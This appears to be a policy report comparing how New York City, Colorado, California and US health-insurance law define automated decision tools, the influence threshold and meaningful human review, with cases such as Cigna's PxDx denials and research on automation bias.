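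In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said the agency had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The low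 number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and where the company had posted the results. This is strong evidence that the city checked badly. It provides little evidence about the influence threshold, because all 32 companies had already published audits and the review did not cover companies that had decided the law did not apply to them.

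According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers help with such audits, the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of published audits and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence would be very hard to find under null compliance, since an applicant can't see how an employer weighs a score.

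The city has since become more willing to enforce its consumer and worker laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (November 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the new commissioner, Sam Levine, asks about them. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) lists a policy statement on AI enforcement from three city agencies among measures that mostly concern pricing, subscriptions and customer service. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

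### What a wider definition would change

Legal risk kept some employers from publishing their audits, and the Comptroller's report documents weak enforcement. The replies to Consumer Reports suggest that many employers consider themselves outside the law. This evidence does not show how many are outside it because of the three situations. The city began enforcing the law only after adopting the final rule, so there is no earlier period of enforcement under a wider definition for comparison.

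Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer uses it. An inspector would then only have to show that an employer had run the software on its applicants, and could ask the vendor for a list of customers. The employer with 40 finalists could no longer avoid the law by merging its interview ratings. But the proposal would also cover scores that no recruiter ever opened, and employers would lose a useful incentive to rely less on the software, since doing so would no longer exempt them. It also would not stop a company with a bad audit from risking a fine instead of publishing the audit.

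The city could measure the effect of the present definition without changing it. It could choose 200 employers at random, require each to disclose its hiring software and the weight it gives each criterion, and count how many have no tool, how many have a tool below the threshold, and how many should have published an audit but had not. The department would have to examine employers that nobody had complained about, which it declined to do in its reply to the Comptroller.

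## Colorado and California: how much machine influence counts

The department that enforces New York City's hiring law narrowed it by rule, but in Colorado the legislature made the changes itself. It passed an act on AI in important decisions in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before the act had taken effect. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start to bind businesses on the same day, but they apply only when the machine has much more influence over the decision. If an employer uses the same hiring tool in both states and a manager properly reviews its output, the employer may owe a rejected applicant in Denver a notice, an explanation and a human review. The California regulations give a rejected applicant in Los Angeles none of these.

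### Two Colorado definitions

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, regulated "high-risk" AI systems. *Senate Bill 26-189* instead regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, for use in a decision about an individual.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequential decision | Has a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on access to a service, or on its cost or terms | "Relates to" access, eligibility, selection or pay; a personalised price counts only if it is likely to limit or deny access |
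| Covered fields | Education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same without legal services, and with narrower entries for employment and housing |
| Influence threshold | AI is a "substantial factor" | The output "materially influences" the decision |
| Fraud detection | Exempt only if it is not a substantial factor | Exempt |
| Main duties before a decision | Reasonable care against discrimination, a risk programme, yearly impact assessments, notice | Notice |
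| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |

The employment entry now covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so a ride-hailing driver who works as an independent contractor would seem to have no rights under the act if software closes his account.

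The list includes other fields in which the act exempts many organisations. Most of the act does not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. Public benefits are also listed, but according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law says the act does not apply to state and local governments. The act would therefore not cover the welfare agency with 1,000 flagged claims. The agency would probably also be exempt because the act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A private contractor making the decisions for the agency could still rely on that exclusion.

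The act excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions, such as scheduling and customer-service triage, but only if they do not materially influence someone's access to a covered service. The exclusions for advertising, search and "differentiated product recommendations" have no such limit. A lender whose software steers some customers towards a more expensive loan could argue that it only recommended a product, even if those customers never learn that a cheaper loan was available.

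The act also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exclusion would cover a program that puts every CV into the same format, but it should not cover one that moves 280 of 300 CVs to a folder nobody opens, because no human reviews those CVs. Summaries are harder to classify. An applicant may be rejected because a summary left out her best qualification, even if it contained no score or recommendation.

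### From "capable of altering" to "affects"

The 2024 act defined "substantial factor" very broadly, as anything generated by AI that assisted in making a consequential decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome. "Materially influence" is therefore not necessarily a lower threshold, although it sounds like one. The 2024 definition is close to the "facilitates" wording in the state bills that Rice and colleagues reviewed.

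Under SB 26-189, an output materially influences a decision only if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and affects the outcome. The legislature thus replaced a test of potential effect with one of actual effect. Suppose software scores a loan applicant and the loan officer approves her without looking at the score. The 2024 definition might have covered the score because it could have changed his mind if he had looked, but under the new definition it did not materially influence the decision.

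The new test is less strict than this example suggests, because the act lists ways an output can affect an outcome, including ranking, scoring, recommending and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". On a broad reading, a ranking could affect the outcome whenever a manager reviews applications in that order, even if he would have picked the same people from an alphabetical list. On a narrower reading, the output must change the result. That would exempt many more decisions but require evidence of what the manager would have done without the software.

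On either reading, a human reviewer does not automatically take a system outside the act, because the definition concerns the output's effect and makes no exception for decisions that a person signs. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that the act has "no categorical human-review exception". The law firm adds that in practice most outputs will be more than trivial factors, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool. This is slightly overstated, because an employer may buy software to save time and later find that its managers ignore the scores. But the firm's point explains why an employer cannot avoid this act as easily as a rule about decisions made "solely" by machine.

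### When the manager agrees with the machine

SB 26-189 lets the Attorney General clarify "materially influence" by rule, including by setting presumptions. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible standards and invited comments on them.

Standard 1 set the lower threshold. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) explains that this standard treated a factor as de minimis only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", regardless of how much more weight other factors had. It presumed material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw the output or it filtered what he saw, and the decision was consistent with the output. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the manager had recorded his own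 judgement before seeing the output. Standard 2 also had a presumption, but gave more weight to the decision-maker's independent analysis and authority. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier to place their tools outside the act under Standard 2.

Business groups objected to drawing conclusions from agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that a correlation between an output and a decision does not show that one caused the other. This is right as a point about evidence. Suppose a manager who relies on a promotion tool agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, and a manager who ignores it but values the same qualities agrees 75 per cent of the time. If both kinds of manager are equally common, one decision that matches the tool raises the chance that the manager relied on it only from 50 to 56 per cent:

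0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) ≈ 0.56.

The better argument for the presumption is that it puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. An employer can have managers write down their own assessments before they see a tool's score.

The consumer lenders' trade association, AFSA (2026), wanted a different kind of rebuttal. It asked that documented policies, such as a bankruptcy, delinquency or credit-score cutoff, count as evidence against material influence, arguing that the software then only automates a rule an employee would have applied by hand. This makes sense for bankruptcy, which is a fact in a public record, but much less sense for a credit score. If a lender refuses everyone below 620, the score alone decides those applications, and a written policy does not make its influence trivial.

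National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that the Department's next draft, on 6 October, moved closer to California's approach but kept a rebuttable presumption. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a tool that scored employees for promotion was presumed to influence the decision even if the manager also interviewed everyone and read their files. So was a tool that ranked applicants from strongest to weakest without giving numbers. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the 26 October hearing still disagreed about cases in which the machine and an independent reviewer reach the same result.

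The Department adopted its final rules around 20 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may materially influence a decision when the decision-maker reviews it, when someone uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information considered, or when someone uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The word "may" leaves each situation open to argument. "Organise" also appears in the act's exclusion for tools that only prepare information for human review, so parties could dispute which provision applies to a tool that puts the applications it rates highest at the top of a pile.

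### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the act was due to take effect. The case, *xAI v. Weiser*, continued after the legislature replaced the act.

xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the new act, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). That gives it until about 18 December, and the law firm notes that it may not file. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says that both sides had agreed to the order. Companies therefore have to comply from 1 January, but enforcement may begin later.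 The rules themselves also need a formal opinion from the Attorney General and publication, and become final 20 days after that.

### Human review after a refusal

Colorado does not require a person to make the original decision. If a covered tool contributed to an adverse outcome, the company must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The person affected can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The act requires the reviewer to:

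- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to do the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its important limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

This control standard is more demanding than one that requires only authority and competence, because the reviewer must also consider primary evidence. A reviewer who sees only an applicant's score and a summary of her CV does not meet the standard if the CV itself is available. It is much harder to establish whether a reviewer "defaults" to the output, because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good system. At the hearing, some people asked whether to test the quality of the review or whether the reviewer changes the outcome.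 Changed outcomes would be easy to measure, but testing for them would encourage reviewers to reverse correct decisions to look independent.

The phrase "commercially reasonable" may weaken the right to review more than any problem with how review is defined. An employer that rejects 295 applicants might receive 30 requests, which would take ten hours at 20 minutes each. A lender that refuses 40,000 applications a year and receives requests at the same rate would need more than 1,300 hours. The lender could call this too expensive, even though it saved far more by automating the original decisions. The adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

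The right to correct data lets an applicant correct a wrong employment date, but the act does not require a company to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If she thinks the software misjudged accurate information, she has to ask for human review.

### What Colorado gained and lost

Supporters of the rewrite argued that the 2024 act would cost too much and cover too many harmless tools. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado because of the act. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the new version narrower and more practical because it no longer treats "every AI-adjacent business tool" as high-risk. That slightly overstates the reach of the old text, which also required a consequential decision, but a company could not easily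 prove that a tool was incapable of altering one. Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor of the rewrite, said in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that the bill protected consumers and was reasonable for businesses to comply with.

The old act was unclear, which also worried people who wanted stronger regulation. In 2024 Consumer Reports complained that the act exempted AI for "narrow procedural tasks" without defining them, so companies might claim that the exemption covered screening out CVs. The rewritten law, SB 26-189, is clearer and stricter on this point. It keeps an exclusion with that name but limits it to tasks that neither generate a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influence the decision, so a CV screener would have trouble qualifying.

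In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of what even the new rules would cost businesses. He asked that businesses have at least 12 months after publication to comply. The Attorney General had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind future enforcement.

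The rewrite removed most of the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. Jones Walker's list of removed duties includes reasonable care, a risk-management programme, an annual impact assessment and reporting discrimination to the Attorney General within 90 days. Colorado's other discrimination laws still apply, and the new act voids contract terms that would make one party to an AI contract pay for the other's discrimination. But the people affected will find it hard to use those laws without statistics. If a tool advances a smaller share of women than of men, each rejected woman may be told that she lacked experience, for example, but none of them can see the difference between the groups. An impact assessment might have revealed it. The new law therefore does more to help people correct mistakes in their own files than to help anyone find a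 bias that affects thousands.

Enforcement also depends almost entirely on the Attorney General's office, because SB 26-189 creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. This is very little for a law that covers seven fields and whose influence threshold depends on how managers use software inside companies.

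### California's three conditions

California's regulations cover technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace" human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out what a person must do for the decision to count as human. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
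3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Colorado's reviewer needs much the same abilities as California's, but a Colorado company that reviews a decision properly is carrying out a duty under an act that still applies. In California, a business that meets all three conditions takes its tool outside the regulations, so each condition makes the exemption harder to claim.

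The regulator reached this threshold by amending its draft of November 2024, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision by supplying a key factor in it. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that commenters complained the definition could cover nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, and that Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. The final text dropped facilitation, which excluded spreadsheets but also excluded tools that supply the main reason for a decision, as long as a person analyses their output. A separate exclusion for ordinary office software, such as the one in Colorado's act, would have met the complaint about spreadsheets without raising the threshold for everything else.

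CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, has since used California's threshold to argue against Colorado's, calling Colorado's "non-de minimis" test significantly lower and asking the state to tighten it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two thresholds "vastly different" and notes that California's regulations also bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy law.

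A covered business in California must notify people before it uses the technology for a significant decision, explain on request how the technology works, and generally let them opt out. In some cases it can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out. California's list of significant decisions includes independent contracting, so a driver who works as a contractor has protection there that he seems to lack under Colorado's employment entry.

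### Five names from a ranked list

Suppose 300 people apply for one job, software ranks them, and a manager interviews the top five and rejects the rest. The table assumes that the employer is large enough for California's regulations to apply, and that the manager understands the ranking and is free to depart from it.

| Wording | He takes the top five without opening a file | He reads all 300 files with the ranking beside him and picks the same five | He records his own five first, then sees that the ranking agrees |
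| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Arguably covered, because the ranking could have changed his mind |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Probably covered, because ranking is a listed form of influence | Probably not covered |
| Colorado's draft Standard 1 | Presumed covered | Presumed covered | Presumed covered, but his record can rebut it |
| California's regulations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

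The two wordings differ most in effect when the manager reads every file, which takes him 50 hours at ten minutes each. In California this review takes the employer outside the regulations, while in Colorado the employer must still send explanations to the 295 rejected applicants. California therefore gives employers a stronger reason to pay for a careful first decision. But an applicant there loses her right to an explanation because of a review she did not see and cannot check.

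A more realistic manager might read the first 20 files and choose the top five. His employer could claim that he met all three of California's conditions, and might be right about those 20 applicants. But he analysed only the list position of the other 280, so the software in effect rejected them. California's regulations should cover those rejections if a regulator treats each one as a separate decision. The employer has a much better argument if the regulator treats the whole hiring round as one decision. The distinction matters less in Colorado, because the ranking plainly influenced what happened to all 300.

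An employer could also use such a list to choose whom to dismiss. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied "primarily" on the system would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output and other relevant information. Newsom objected that the bill's notice requirements would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools. In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. If a manager dismisses the bottom five people on a ranked list without opening their files, he has clearly relied "primarily" on the software. Whether AI made the decision "alone" depends on whether his signature counts as a human decision.

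## Health insurance denials: when a person signs without reviewing

American health insurance law has dealt for decades with people who sign denials without reviewing them. Insurers pay only for care that is "medically necessary", and many states allow only a doctor or a similar professional to deny payment on the grounds that care is not. This is a process standard because it regulates who makes the decision. California's version, in force for more than two decades, reserves these denials for a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", but sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

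### 300,000 denials in two months

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to the investigation, it worked like this:

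1. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it accepted each test or procedure.
2. After a patient had received a test, software compared the codes on the bill with the list.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
4. If they didn't, the software sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denials in batches without opening patient files.

"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. That is about 40 hours' work at the average speed, but spending two minutes on each claim would have taken her more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

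The system made denials cheap. Former executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated this would produce 17,800 new denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims would probably have cost more than they saved. A strict duty of review can therefore protect patients even if doctors never catch a mistake, because the insurer may decide a small claim isn't worth contesting. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, saw paying such claims as waste, and argued that the system blocked unneeded care and that everyone gains from lower costs.

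Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to see how van Terheyden could have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor apparently consulted the records and still got it wrong, so having a person review the records does not guarantee a correct decision.

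### Cigna's reply and the ruling so far

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and never stopped anyone from receiving care, because reviews took place after treatment. Its fullest reply is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a California class action. In it, Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It also quotes the investigation as saying that PxDx simply let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, although the article was reporting Muney's view in that sentence. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx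 is an "algorithm".

In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to throw out the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not decide whether reviews took 1.2 seconds. He did interpret the insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. The judge held that the plans could not reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to California's physician rule, adding that a doctor who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

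The ruling clearly rejects nominal review but leaves open how much review would have been enough. The judge also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits. The remaining dispute is about process, so Cigna could lose even if it was entitled to refuse every bill.

In his one finding of fact, the judge accepted that Cigna had never used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna sends a particular letter after a PxDx denial and had no such letters for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Patients evidently find it hard to tell which process was used to deny their claims.

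The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two, only one of whom still has a claim under California law. Under the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the plaintiffs would ask the court on 29 October to let them represent other patients, and Cigna would reply in January 2027. When that second document was filed, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, but no court had decided whether its doctors really reviewed the claims. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

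### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing-home stay

In a lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older Americans. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses the tool to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on similar past patients.

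UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who alone can deny coverage and do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to help plan a patient's discharge and decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary.

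The tool could affect coverage even if all of this is true. Suppose each review has a 10 per cent chance of ending a patient's coverage. If an optimistic prediction leads the coordinator to schedule three reviews in a month instead of one, the chance that coverage ends rises from 10 to about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³), even though no doctor has seen the prediction. A rule that applies only when the doctor relied on the output would miss this influence. Coordinators may also be under pressure to match the prediction. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length.

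The complaint's widely quoted error rate for the tool, above 90 per cent, is based on how often patients who appealed won. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If so, appeals have shown fewer than 2 in 1,000 denials to be wrong and reveal little about the rest. A Senate staff report of October 2024, also widely quoted, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The report is good evidence that something changed, but it can't separate the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures. Its rates also concern requests for approval in advance, while the lawsuit is largely about ending stays already under way.

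The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a second judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it designed, used and supervised nH Predict, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, but not the source code. She left for later the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they claim that members overpaid for insurance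 that did not include the promised review. On that theory, a member could be owed money even if a doctor would also have denied her the care.

### What newer laws require of the reviewer

California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid the law by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. Several other states followed, and federal rules for Medicare Advantage had already changed in 2024.

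| Law | Who must decide | What the reviewer must consider | Inspection or reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 1120 (2025) | A competent licensed professional; software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of necessity | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | Regulators may inspect the tool, and the insurer must review its performance periodically |
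| Medicare Advantage rules (2024) | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a denial | Medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes | Ordinary federal audits |
| Texas, SB 815 (September 2025) | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Nothing new | The regulator may inspect the insurer's use of the tool |
| Maryland, HB 820 (October 2025) | Software may not replace the professional or deny care | Much the same as in California | Insurers report whether they used such a tool in denials |
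| Nebraska, LB 77 (January 2026) | AI may not be the "sole basis" of a denial | Nothing specific to AI | Insurers disclose their use of AI |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (July 2026) | A medical director must review each denial individually, using independent judgement | More than another source's recommendation | Nothing specific to AI |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires a log of which pages the doctor opened, the record a court would most need in a case like Cigna's. Insurers in California and in Medicare Advantage also face deadlines, which push reviewers to work faster.

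The information requirements do more to prevent signing without review. Cigna says its doctors looked at procedure and diagnosis codes, which are not a clinical history, so even its own account of PxDx might fall short of SB 1120. That law came into force after the denials in the lawsuit. Arizona's duty to review each denial individually would rule out signing 50 at once, but not opening and closing 50 files in quick succession. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy because an insurer can point to a doctor's signature as a second basis for the denial, much as companies did with decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

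The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said in February 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers may use software to predict the length of a patient's stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. The agency later proposed more rules on AI but left them out of its April 2025 final rule. State insurance laws have limited reach because federal law largely exempts plans that employers fund themselves, which cover about two-thirds of American workers insured through their jobs.

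### How often people correct a wrong machine

These laws assume that a professional who looks at a case will notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green tested that assumption against existing research. The 41 policies he examined restricted solely automated decisions, stressed that officials may depart from the software's output, or required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Before an agency adopts a system, he would require it to show that its proposed form of oversight works.

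Experiments with doctors support his pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

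Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half of them received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the physicians had been taught to check AI output and were free to ignore it.

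The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an image-labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An insurer could produce the same effect without forbidding doctors to approve claims, for instance by letting them deny a claim with one click but asking them to write a paragraph to approve it.

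Human review helped in a child-protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a period when a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were more likely to go against the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right. They had spoken to the caller or read the report and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence the score did not reflect. This was an observational study of one office, and the staff did not catch every error. Still, they worked under very different conditions from the former Cigna doctors, who described working without patient files and with a monthly scorecard showing how fast each doctor had cleared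 PxDx cases.

### Measuring whether a review is real

A regulator who wanted to enforce a duty of review could start by checking how long the doctor spent on each claim. A very short time can prove that nobody read the file, but a doctor can also let a long time pass without reading it. If the law required four minutes per claim, the insurer's software could disable the "deny" button for four minutes while the doctor answered email, or let her open 20 claims at once and run all the timers together.

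The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse, is just as easy to fake. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong, and the regulator expects doctors to reverse about 5 per cent. A careful doctor who reverses 50 of the wrong denials has the same override rate as a careless one who reverses 50 at random, though the careless doctor corrects only about 5 wrong denials and makes the insurer pay about 45 claims it didn't owe. An insurer could also have its software recommend denying some obviously valid claims so that the doctors have something to reverse.

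Requiring doctors to write down a decision and their reasons before they see the software's output addresses automation bias more directly. But under PxDx, doctors received only claims the software had already marked for denial, so they would know its recommendation as soon as they received a claim. For this to work, the insurer would have to mix in claims the software would have approved, and someone would have to check that the reasons weren't pasted from a template.

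The best of these measures is to plant errors, as airports do when they add fake weapons to the scanner images of passengers' bags. If an auditor puts 40 wrong denials in a doctor's queue and she catches 12, her estimated catch rate is 30 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 18 to 45 per cent. This tests whether she catches wrong denials, which is the purpose of the physician rule. She can't pass by waiting or by reversing denials at random, provided that the auditor also counts how many correct denials she reverses. An insurer could still warn its staff when a test was coming. If it chose the planted claims itself, it could use mistakes that no doctor would miss, such as a refusal to pay for setting a broken leg. A regulator could instead use denials that outside reviewers had already overturned, with the names changed. A good candidate would be the denial of van Terheyden's blood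 test, which the second Cigna doctor to consider it wrongly upheld.

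## What the cases share and where they differ

The promises about nuclear launch and the physician rules for insurance denials have almost nothing in common as law, but their drafters had to define the same three things. The table compares those definitions across all seven cases, two of which involve a pair of rules each. It also shows who first decides whether the rule applies and what outsiders know about compliance.

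| Rule | Scope test | Influence threshold | Control standard | Who first decides coverage | Known compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear launch promises | Using nuclear weapons; some texts add warning and advice | Mostly unstated | "Human in the loop", "control" or "involvement", undefined | Each nuclear state | No public evidence |
| Geneva text on autonomous weapons | Weapons capable of selecting and killing without an operator | Very high: the machine can complete the attack | "Control and human judgement" | Each state | Not binding |
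| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects | "Solely" automated, including token review | Human intervention on request | The organisation | Mainly court cases |
| EU AI Act | List of uses in eight fields | Low, with exemptions for minor influence | An overseer able to understand, override and stop the system | The provider | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Effects on a client's rights or interests | Any support for the decision | A person decides at Levels III and IV | The department | Few published assessments |
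| New York City's hiring law | Hiring and promotion | Sole factor, heaviest factor or overruling others | None; audit and notice only | The employer | 18 audits found among 391 employers; number covered unknown |
| Colorado | List of seven fields | "Materially influences" | Review of the evidence on request | The company | Starts in January 2027 |
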